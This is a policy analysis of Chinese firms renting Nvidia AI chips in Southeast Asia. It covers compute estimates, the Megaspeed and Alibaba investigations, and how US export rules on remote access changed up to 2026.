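The Carnegie Endowment also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries, though not all of them necessarily got it. The US government justifies its chip controls mainly on military grounds, so officials might worry more about a state institute that rents a few hundred chips than about a video app that rents tens of thousands.

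### How much computing power the rentals add up to

There is no public count of the chips running abroad for Chinese customers. Available estimates combine reported contracts, announced projects and guesses about what remains unreported.

Most of them use H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak 8-bit speed as a multiple of an H100's. One H100-equivalent is therefore roughly equal to a TPP of 15,832, and a B200 counts as about 2.5. Like TPP, the unit doesn't account for memory or software, which can matter as much as speed for running a finished model.

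ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026, estimates that Chinese companies could remotely use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents. That would make remote use their largest source of computing power, at 36% of the total, ahead of Chinese-made chips (904,000), legal imports (460,000) and smuggling (452,000). The estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws at random from a range of possible sizes for each known project abroad, with a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The results run from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty is about a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

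The estimate is probably a poor measure of rental alone. It includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, some of which may belong to their subsidiaries, and it relies on reports of projects that may not have been finished.

A companion article in ChinaTalk starts instead from demand, estimating how much computing power China would need to train its models and serve their users. It also arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, and the two authors did not compare numbers until they had finished. The agreement is encouraging, but the second author admits to a good deal of guesswork. The two estimates also agree only on the total, which would be the same if the figure for remote access were too high and the figure for smuggling too low by the same amount. That is a real possibility, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000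 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets lower and upper bounds on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from deals reported in the press. The upper bound, about 9 million, is all the capacity that customers from any country could rent. King calculates it by taking the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025 and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that offer no cloud services, and the capacity that the leading American labs use. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if the press reports are accurate. Even the lower bound may include future capacity, since King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" computing power in Malaysia.

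The two articles also differ on how much rentals add to the computing power available to China. King says ChinaTalk's figure of about a million would increase it by at least 80%. ChinaTalk's own totals imply about 56%, because they include more chips inside China. Either increase would be large. Epoch AI's widely used figures for the computing power Chinese companies own leave out what they rent abroad, as its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains.

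Contract values are more available than chip counts but easier to misread. Tencent's deals with Oracle and the Japanese company, together with all of Nscale's Chinese business, total about $11.2 billion in payments promised over several years. Tencent's lease from Oracle works out at $1.4 billion a year. Nscale has $3 billion of agreements but received only $24 million from ByteDance's subsidiary in 2025.

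Power capacity figures, given in megawatts, can refer to plans even further off. In September 2026, Aolani said that 22,000 chips due in early 2027 would bring its total to more than 48,000 chips and 100 megawatts. Without them, it would have had about 26,000, fewer than the 36,000 that ByteDance alone was reportedly going to use. The following month, Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, to start operating in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). At Aolani's ratio of about two kilowatts per chip, that would power roughly 240,000 chips. But letters of intent are usually not binding, and an industry insider told Yicai Global in late November that Nvidia had suspended server shipments to Malaysia and three neighboring countries because of the new US rule.

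Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of data center capacity across Southeast Asia at about 32–63%. "China-linked" could refer to an owner, an investor or a tenant. Data centers also hold many ordinary servers, so the figure does not measure the share of advanced AI chips that Chinese companies rent.

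### Why companies rent

Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad partly because they can't legally get Blackwell chips any other way. Even for the older H200, the US government reportedly limits each customer to 75,000 chips. TechSpot quotes a data center executive in Singapore who called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware and want to follow the export rules.

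Chinese manufacturers can't fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese chips are also harder to use because their software is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can train on Chinese chips if they have to, but at a higher cost.

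Renting abroad also seems to be much cheaper than using restricted chips inside China. Tencent's reported terms with Oracle come to $70,000 per chip over five years, or about $1.60 per hour if the chips are available around the clock. How that compares with other prices depends on which chips Oracle is supplying, but the price in the disputed documents about Moonshot's servers in Qingyang was about four and a half times the going US rate. Nvidia also would not service broken smuggled chips, while a company renting abroad can leave repairs to the operator.

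Renting chips may not save cash in the short run. Tencent would pay Oracle about $2.1 billion upfront. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent's cash flow turned negative for the first time in more than a decade, and its chief financial officer blamed prepayments for computing power and spending on AI infrastructure.

Some of this computing power would probably be outside China even without export controls. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. It reportedly wanted the Malaysian cluster to do research outside China and serve customers worldwide. Counting every rented chip as a way around the rules therefore overstates the effect of rentals on AI development in China, though a model ByteDance trains in Malaysia can also run in China.

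The delay in sending data over long distances is unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using remote chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk's supply-side article argues that it probably does. The chips in a cluster must exchange results very quickly with each other, but an engineer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a reply. Alibaba and ByteDance have also reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia. Restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad, which a reader raises in a comment below the article, are a more plausible obstacle. They would affect what a company could train on in Malaysia, but it could still use other data there.

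Demand rose again in November 2026. Reuters reported on November 12 that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China before Washington could restrict the practice (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). The companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would help a bill on remote access pass Congress. Three unnamed people said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity overseas and that other companies had already contacted data center operators. Two of the three said that smaller AI labs were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. BIS acted instead of Congress, and its rule took effect a week after the article appeared.

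## Megaspeed: rental and suspected diversion in one company

US officials had been looking into Megaspeed for about two years when BIS staff began drawing up their two lists in August 2026. The company rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba, and US officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China. An order for servers doesn't show whether the buyer plans to keep them in Malaysia or ship them on.

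### The company and its purchases

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that it registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Since November 2023 its sole owner has been Swiftdata, another Singaporean company, then newly formed. The two companies have the same sole director. The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 and found an interior design firm there.

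Megaspeed's accounts show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). But the 2024 cash flow statement shows less than $1 million going into investing activities, where one would expect to see server purchases, though subsidiaries may have bought the servers.

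Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, and later called the company the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. On December 1, 2026, Reuters reported on internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in all. That total includes loans, customer deposits, leases and contract amendments, and some of the entries overlap, so it does not measure chip purchases. The same server could appear once when Megaspeed ordered it, again when a customer paid a deposit on it, and again when one subsidiary passed it to another.

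The hardware orders are more informative. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded its largest ones with Aivres, the California company that was also to supply Aolani. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) itemizes them:

| Order | Recorded value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 "computing modules" | $804 million | $3.2 million |
| 2,362 servers with H100 chips | $578 million | $245,000 |
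| 2,248 servers with H200 chips | $547 million | $243,000 |
| 1,088 servers with H100 chips | $265 million | $244,000 |
| 818 servers with H200 chips | About $199 million | $243,000 |

Judging by their price of $3.2 million each, the GB300 "modules" are almost certainly whole racks of 72 AI chips, which would make about 18,000 chips. The other servers usually hold eight chips each, which would add about another 52,000. Together the orders come to roughly 97,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies could use remotely. That assumes Aivres delivered everything, but Reuters could not establish which orders it filled.

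Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. Neither company responded to Reuters. Nvidia said it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

Megaspeed mostly rents space for its servers from other companies. In May 2025 it recorded a seven-year agreement with YTL DC South in Malaysia for 96 megawatts, worth $897 million. Aolani's figures imply two kilowatts per chip, so 96 megawatts would power about 48,000 chips. A second Malaysian site, of 100 megawatts, was still a proposal in August 2025. Smaller leases with three other operators in Malaysia were worth a total of $241 million. Megaspeed also planned to install 85 racks of GB200s, the GB300's predecessor, at a data center in Bangkok in April 2025.

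So the chips a Chinese user uses could be in servers that one company's subsidiary bought from a second company and keeps in a building that a third operates. Each company might truthfully tell an inspector that it did not know who was using the chips.

### How Alibaba got the use of the chips

Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Alibaba was using Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean shell company. A Cayman Islands entity ultimately owned by Alibaba controlled the shell company. The shell company appears to be Apex Enterprise Solutions, which later reports call Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary.

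Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, when Apex was only six months old, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reading of corporate and customs records. On June 18, 2024, Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance. Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix as collateral and began importing Nvidia chips within a week.

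A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit of the kind neoclouds usually want before they buy chips. That explanation is reasonable, and Aolani seems to have been in a similar position.

Alibaba's later deposits were large enough to pay for the machines. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Each comes to about $3.45 million per system, slightly more than Speedmatrix's recorded price for a GB300 rack. The two entries amend the same agreement, so one may partly replace the other, and the records don't prove that Apex paid either sum in full. But Reuters had separately reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing power in Southeast Asia.

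Megaspeed also seems to have bought some of its hardware to match what Alibaba ordered. One agreement that The Straits Times lists among Alibaba's deals covers 2,248 computing modules, exactly the number of H200 servers in one of Speedmatrix's orders. Another, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Nvidia's advertised 16-bit speed for each AI chip in a GB300 rack is 2.5 petaflops without sparsity. The 249 racks that Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025 would therefore supply:

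249 × 72 × 2.5 = 44,820 petaflops

Two exact matches are hard to attribute to chance. They suggest that Speedmatrix ordered at least these two batches for Alibaba, which could not have bought the GB300s itself without a license. Reuters did not draw this connection, and the records do not list the chips' final users.

It is unclear whether this makes Alibaba the real buyer. Alibaba may have provided most of the money and determined what Megaspeed ordered. If Megaspeed had defaulted on the 2024 deposit, Alibaba might also have ended up with shares in the company that held the servers. But the deposits were refundable, and the agreement runs only to March 2028, after which Megaspeed could rent the machines to someone else. An owner would not normally get its money back and leave the machines behind. The distinction could matter legally because the 2023 rules were meant to curb shipments of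 chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies, as AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) notes.

None of this is evidence of smuggling, and Reuters found nothing in the records showing that hardware reached China. If anything, Alibaba's deposits give Megaspeed an innocent reason for buying so many chips, since a customer that has paid billions for computing power in Malaysia will expect it to be there. But such a large legitimate business would also make a small amount of diversion easier to hide, because a few hundred missing servers would be a small fraction of Speedmatrix's orders.

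The New York Times has traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those servers may deserve more attention from investigators than the billions in Alibaba contracts, but their connection to Huang's other companies doesn't establish that Megaspeed diverted them.

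### The investigations

The US government published its own chronology on November 17, 2026, in the Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). It says that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring the chip trade, but it does not describe the activity. The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after Commerce's request for Nvidia's sales records, Nvidia's "no sell" listing, and the joint US-Singaporean site check at which agents interviewed Alice Huang, all in May and June 2025.

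The June check may have revealed little about the hardware. Singaporean officers took part, which suggests that it happened in Singapore, while Megaspeed's largest recorded orders were for its Malaysian subsidiary. Agents could have examined contracts and questioned managers in Singapore, but they would have had to go to Malaysia to count the servers.

Speedmatrix's order for GB300s from Aivres is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia's "no sell" listing. The records don't show whether Aivres delivered the racks, so it is unclear whether the listing stopped Megaspeed from getting them through another company. Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List, so Aivres could still have sold it many ordinary items without a license.

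Alice Huang's role at the company is also unclear. Business filings list her as managing director only from March to November 2023, but the joint statement calls her the chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left on August 30, 2025, and has had no role since. Singapore's government says she downplayed her role (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). If the US description is correct, the public filings did not show who was running the company and would have misled anyone who relied on them for know-your-customer checks.

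The handover to the Justice Department is also disputed. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) summarizes reports by the New York Times and Bloomberg that Commerce's investigation stalled after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned a senior Commerce official. Commerce officials deny that the senior official told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). In their joint statement, the two departments present the handover as the next step after the site check and say they are correcting inaccurate reporting. But they give no date for the handover and describe no investigative step after June 2025, so the statement does not rule out a pause.

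In October 2025, Singapore's police said they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law, after a US senator had asked Commerce to look into the company. The inquiry reportedly concerns possible false declarations. The police are relying on domestic law because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this policy on November 24, 2026, while saying that Singapore helps American officials with their checks and does not want companies to use the country to get around US restrictions. The police could therefore pursue a company that lied about where its servers were going, but probably not one that declared its shipments honestly and then rented the chips to Alibaba.

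Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. On November 12, it said it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and make a full inventory of its chips. The inventory could do much to settle the suspicion of diversion if outsiders could check it against Nvidia's and Aivres's sales records.

### What happened in November 2026

Most of the attention on Megaspeed in November was about Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to gather information. Nobody has proved this publicly, and China calls the accusations groundless. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that its secrets or US national security had been compromised, according to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026). The allegation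 relevant to chip access, which Reuters could not verify, is that she used the relationship to help arrange smuggling deals.

Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement and made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. It reinstated Huang 11 days later. Nvidia says it is cooperating with congressional investigations and has answered the government's request for documents about Megaspeed.

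The scandal also exposed a dispute within the administration. On November 13, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months favored putting Megaspeed on the Entity List (Reuters, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*, 2026). He blamed the Commerce Department, which Howard Lutnick heads, for the delay. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to a transcription by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026).

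Agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive 17 months earlier, so fear of warning the suspects and leading them to destroy evidence was a weak reason to hold back a listing during the investigation. Commerce may have had other reasons to wait, such as wanting stronger evidence or avoiding a confrontation with Alibaba.

BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies on November 23, the day Jensen Huang returned and ten days after Bessent's remarks. Given the timing, political pressure seems to have hurried the decision, although BIS may already have been preparing it. The other six included Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and, more surprisingly, Apex. Bloomberg reported that Apex might be the first Alibaba subsidiary the United States had listed, and that it was unclear what findings had led to its listing.

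Alibaba called the addition of Apex "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues. This denial covers only diversion, so it could be true even if Apex rented every chip in the contracts. BIS gave the same reason for all seven companies, a significant risk of involvement in diversion, so it did not say whether its concern was that Apex might have smuggled chips or that it rented them.

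Reports through early December mention no charges against Megaspeed, Apex or Alice Huang. The criminal investigation of Megaspeed and the Singaporean inquiry were still open in late November. The Justice Department said in its statement that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

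## Why export rules did not clearly cover rentals in August 2026

BIS listed Apex because of a risk of diversion and did not say that renting Megaspeed's chips was itself a violation. That would have been hard to argue under the rules in force in August 2026. The EAR restrict exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS had advised since 2009 that a company selling time on its computers is generally doing none of these. The chip rules BIS issued from 2022 onward mostly concerned who could acquire the chips and did not change that advice.

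### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to a business that lets customers run programs on its computers over the internet. BIS replied in January 2009 that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

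By the same reasoning, a provider is not the exporter when a customer sends its results abroad, and it does not have to ask about the customer's nationality. DeButts (2014), summarizing the opinion for software companies, concluded that they did not have to police what their users did. A provider could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company without knowing the company was Chinese, and in most cases its ignorance would not be a violation either.

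Export rules could still apply to some rentals. A provider that sends the customer controlled software, or technical instructions that are not public, is exporting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that some services could be unlawful because of what they helped the customer do, even though the Export Administration Regulations did not otherwise apply to them.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned online stores whose customers use a program on the store's server without downloading it. The bureau found that no software was exported, because the foreign user only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The same was true even for certain foreign government agencies using encryption software that the seller would have needed a license to send them. A third opinion, from 2011, covered cloud computing and foreign nationals. All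 three were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and companies relied on them widely, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

An advisory opinion answers one company's questions about the facts it has described, and BIS wrote in its 2009 opinion that different facts might lead to different obligations. The company that requested that opinion had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running, and that its software sent each job to whichever machines were free. Neither is necessarily true when a Chinese company leases a whole cluster for five years.

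The difference between a shared cloud and a dedicated cluster mattered in one part of the 2009 opinion. At the time, BIS let companies ship some computers abroad without a license on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition could not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. The operator of a dedicated cluster can tell which machines a customer is using, so BIS could have argued that its opinion was never about such leases. But the opinion's main argument would still apply, because the operator of a dedicated cluster, like a cloud provider, doesn't ship the customer anything.

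### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. It also required a license for items that would help build or run a supercomputer there. These requirements applied to whoever shipped or transferred the items. A Chinese company could still rent a supercomputer in another country, or have a subsidiary buy one there.

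A commenter on the rule pointed out that Chinese customers could move their work to computers in other countries, perhaps even in the United States, and that Americans who helped with supercomputing, unlike those who helped chip factories, did not seem to be restricted. The commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to clarify what it intended, given its opinions of 2009 and 2011. A year later, BIS answered that it was "also concerned" about cloud services undermining the controls and was still considering how to respond. It did not claim that the controls already covered these services, and it did not withdraw the opinions. This exchange is strong evidence that BIS saw a gap in the controls.

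BIS created the headquarters test in its October 2023 rule. By then, it had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. The rule required a license for such purchases, but BIS only asked for comments on the use of foreign data centers.

The headquarters test applied when the seller knew that advanced chips were going to a Chinese company or one of its foreign subsidiaries. BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centers abroad to train their models, and gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider with servers in another country. The test did not mention Chinese customers of a foreign provider, such as a Thai one. BIS separately required licenses for shipments to a larger group of countries, whoever the buyer was, but Thailand and Malaysia were not among them.

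The test might have covered some rentals of chips made outside the United States, as most of Nvidia's are. BIS wrote that the test applied to such chips if a Chinese company was a party to the transaction in any role, including as the "end-user". If a tenant in Beijing counted as the end user of chips in Thailand, the sale to the Thai operator would have needed a license.

The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. A tenant uses the chips but doesn't receive them in the ordinary sense of the word. BIS could reply that it reads such terms broadly. It told another commenter that sending a machine to a repair shop or warehouse is an in-country transfer, because the shop or warehouse becomes a new end user. It made an exception for repairs done at the owner's site, as long as the owner keeps "possession and control" of the machine.

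The operator of a rented cluster keeps possession of it. An operator that rents by the hour clearly keeps control as well, but one that leases a whole cluster to a single tenant for years may not. BIS did not say in 2023 whether the operator keeps control under such a lease.

The rule put no restrictions on cloud providers, as the law firm Covington noted in *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). BIS instead asked whether it should regulate customers' access to computing power for large AI models, and how a provider would recognize a customer that was developing one. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, replied that overlapping regulations could undermine American leadership.

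### Customer checks and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024. It proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would also have had to check their customers.

The proposal would have given the government information without barring anyone from renting. A Chinese customer could have identified itself and kept renting. It could also have switched to a Thai or Malaysian operator with its own servers, because the proposal did not cover those operators. The proposal relied on the president's emergency powers, so it did not change the 2009 opinion. The department had not finalized it when the Biden administration left office a year later.

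In its last days, that administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for trusted companies and low-risk countries. A Thai operator would then have needed a license or an exception to buy GB300s, which would have given BIS a chance to ask about the operator's customers. But the rule bound the companies selling chips to the operator, so a Chinese company could still have rented from any operator that had acquired its chips lawfully, subject to any conditions BIS had attached.

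The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled some of the models trained on rented chips. It required licenses to export the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights, if the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The control extended to weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. Smaller models and open-weight models were exempt, according to *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* by the law firm King & Spalding.

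Only a very large rental would have reached that threshold. Each AI chip in a GB300 performs 2.5 petaflops at 16 bits, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a tenant had 10,000 of them and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, which is plausible for a large training run, the time needed would be:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

A Chinese company could avoid the control by training a smaller model or by publishing a model's weights, as Moonshot promised to do with Kimi K3. BIS also added a warning sign for American cloud companies to its compliance guidance. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the warning sign concerned providers in the United States that train an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then hand over the weights. It has little bearing on a cluster in Southeast Asia.

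On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally repealed the rule in November 2026, confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. A Thai operator could therefore buy GB300s without a license and without fear of enforcement by BIS.

However, BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not repeal it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and another firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026), reported that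 it was still in the published regulations in mid-2026. Many sales of chips to Southeast Asian operators that summer therefore formally needed a license that BIS had said it would not require. Lacking that license was a legal defect in how the operators got their chips, but it did not make the rental an export.

### Rentals that could already be unlawful

A policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies came closer to covering rentals than anything else BIS published before November 2026 (BIS, 2025). BIS issued the statement the same day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and described it as an update to its earlier advisory opinions.

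The statement identified three activities that might need a license. The first was supplying advanced chips to a data center that would use them to train models for a company headquartered in China. The second was an in-country transfer of chips that a data center already had, if the new user would train models for such a company. The third was support from a "U.S. person" for such training. That category includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies.

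All three applied only if the party involved also knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American supplier that knew its Thai customer would train Moonshot's next chatbot did not need a license on that ground alone. The statement also covered only training, so it didn't directly address a tenant that rented chips to run a finished model.

BIS was mostly describing controls it already had. The "catch-all" controls in the EAR require a license to send almost any item to someone who will use it for certain weapons or for military intelligence. The companion controls on US persons are better suited to rentals because they cover services. BIS wrote in 2009 that a cloud provider could violate them without exporting anything, for instance by knowingly and directly helping a missile program in certain countries or a biological weapons program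 anywhere.

An American cloud company is a US person wherever its servers are, so if Oracle knew that a tenant in Malaysia was training a model for Chinese military intelligence, it would need a license to continue. A Thai company is not a US person, though an American engineer on its staff is. BIS has said that a foreign employer does not fall under these restrictions just because it employs an American, unless it knows about both the employee's status and the violation. A foreign operator could avoid this control in circumstances where an American competitor could not.

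These controls depend heavily on what counts as knowledge. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen, so an operator cannot protect itself by refusing to ask obvious questions. BIS also said in its statement that training models on advanced chips could enable weapons and military-intelligence uses in China. The law firm Hughes Hubbard expected BIS to build future cases on the "high probability" standard (*BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*).

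A prosecutor might therefore argue that any large Chinese training run has a high probability of military use, but this argument would be weak for an ordinary commercial model. BIS wrote only of "potential", and a model's potential to help an intelligence agency does not show that one will probably use it. The argument would be much stronger if the tenant had known ties to such an agency.

BIS had two ways to act without proving a violation. It warned in the statement that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that might support these uses, even if the company had broken no rule. BIS could also notify a company in an "is-informed" letter that a particular activity needs a license. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said these letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licenses, according to S&P Global.

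BIS used such a letter in June 2026 to restrict access to Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown found it notable that BIS had relied on the military-intelligence provisions to control access, and had apparently assumed it already had power over remote use. A similar letter could have required a cloud company to get a license before serving a particular Chinese tenant. But it would have bound only its recipient, which could have cited the three opinions on BIS's website.

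### The rules of 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chips such as Nvidia's H200, did require exporters to disclose some remote users. Exporters seeking case-by-case review of sales to China or Macau had to list the intended cloud customers located or headquartered in any of eight countries, including China and Russia, so they had to get those names from the buyer.

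If the buyer planned to offer cloud services, the exporter also had to verify that the buyer would not give trained model weights to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agreed. Military users and companies on the Entity List could not have remote access. BIS released the rule a day after the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access, and Mayer Brown thought the two efforts appeared aligned (*Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

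These conditions applied only to companies seeking a license to send the chips from the United States to China or Macau. GB300s did not qualify, since each of their AI chips has a TPP of at least 40,000, almost twice the rule's ceiling. In August 2026, a data center in China with licensed H200s therefore faced stricter explicit conditions on remote use than one in Thailand with much more powerful GB300s, for which BIS would not enforce any license requirement.

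The rule was also stricter on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries than on the companies themselves. A Chinese company could ask for case-by-case review of H200s going to China, but its Malaysian subsidiary still faced a presumption of denial. Renting from an unrelated operator avoided both procedures.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test still applied to those subsidiaries. Sellers had doubted this because the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing, had moved the test for the most powerful chips to a different part of the EAR. On June 17, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers containing the chips.

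The 2023 version of the rule required a license only if the seller knew the chips were going to a Chinese-owned company. The version in force in 2026 imposed strict liability, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), so BIS could act against a seller that did not know who owned its customer.

BIS let genuine data center operators that otherwise complied with the EAR keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells read this as covering even chips that had arrived without a required license. Chinese companies already renting from these operators could presumably continue.

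BIS might have used one phrase in the guidance against rentals. The guidance described the license requirement as applying when chips are "for" companies headquartered in China, and someone could argue that chips an operator buys to fill a Chinese tenant's order are for the tenant. But BIS was answering a question about subsidiaries, and it would be odd to ban a business worth billions of dollars through the word "for" while telling data centers that they could carry on.

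### Three cases under the law of August 2026

#### A Chinese laboratory rents GB300s from a Thai operator

If the operator had no Chinese parent and the laboratory was training an ordinary commercial model, the operator could buy the GB300s without facing a license requirement that BIS would enforce, because the bureau added its own requirement for Thailand only in November, as Morrison Foerster explains. Renting the chips out was not an export under the 2009 opinion, and the catch-all and US-person controls did not apply unless the parties knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

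If the laboratory rented by the hour, the arrangement was therefore very probably lawful. The law firm Wiley similarly writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before the November rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would need a license.

The answer was less certain if the laboratory had paid for the servers in advance, chosen the model and rented the whole cluster for five years. BIS could then argue that the laboratory was the real end user from the start, or became one when it took over the machines. If either argument succeeded, the headquarters test would apply. The operator would answer that it owned and housed the chips, and that BIS had known about such arrangements since at least 2023 without saying that they needed a license. The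 operator had the better argument, but neither BIS nor a court had decided the matter.

Kratsios's claim about Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand could describe either version.

#### The laboratory's Thai subsidiary buys the GB300s

The sale to the subsidiary needed a license under the headquarters test, and BIS would by default have refused to grant one. Criminal penalties require a willful violation, but selling without a license would have violated the rule even if the subsidiary had concealed its parent. For this reason, Crowell & Moring advised sellers to trace each customer's ultimate owners.

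If the parent's engineers in Beijing then logged in to the servers, the violation would still be the sale, because logging in would not be a separate export of the chips. A seller accused over a sale between May 2025 and May 2026 might say it had thought BIS was no longer enforcing the test, but BIS would disagree. Its spokesperson said the license requirements had "been in place since 2023", according to Quartz.

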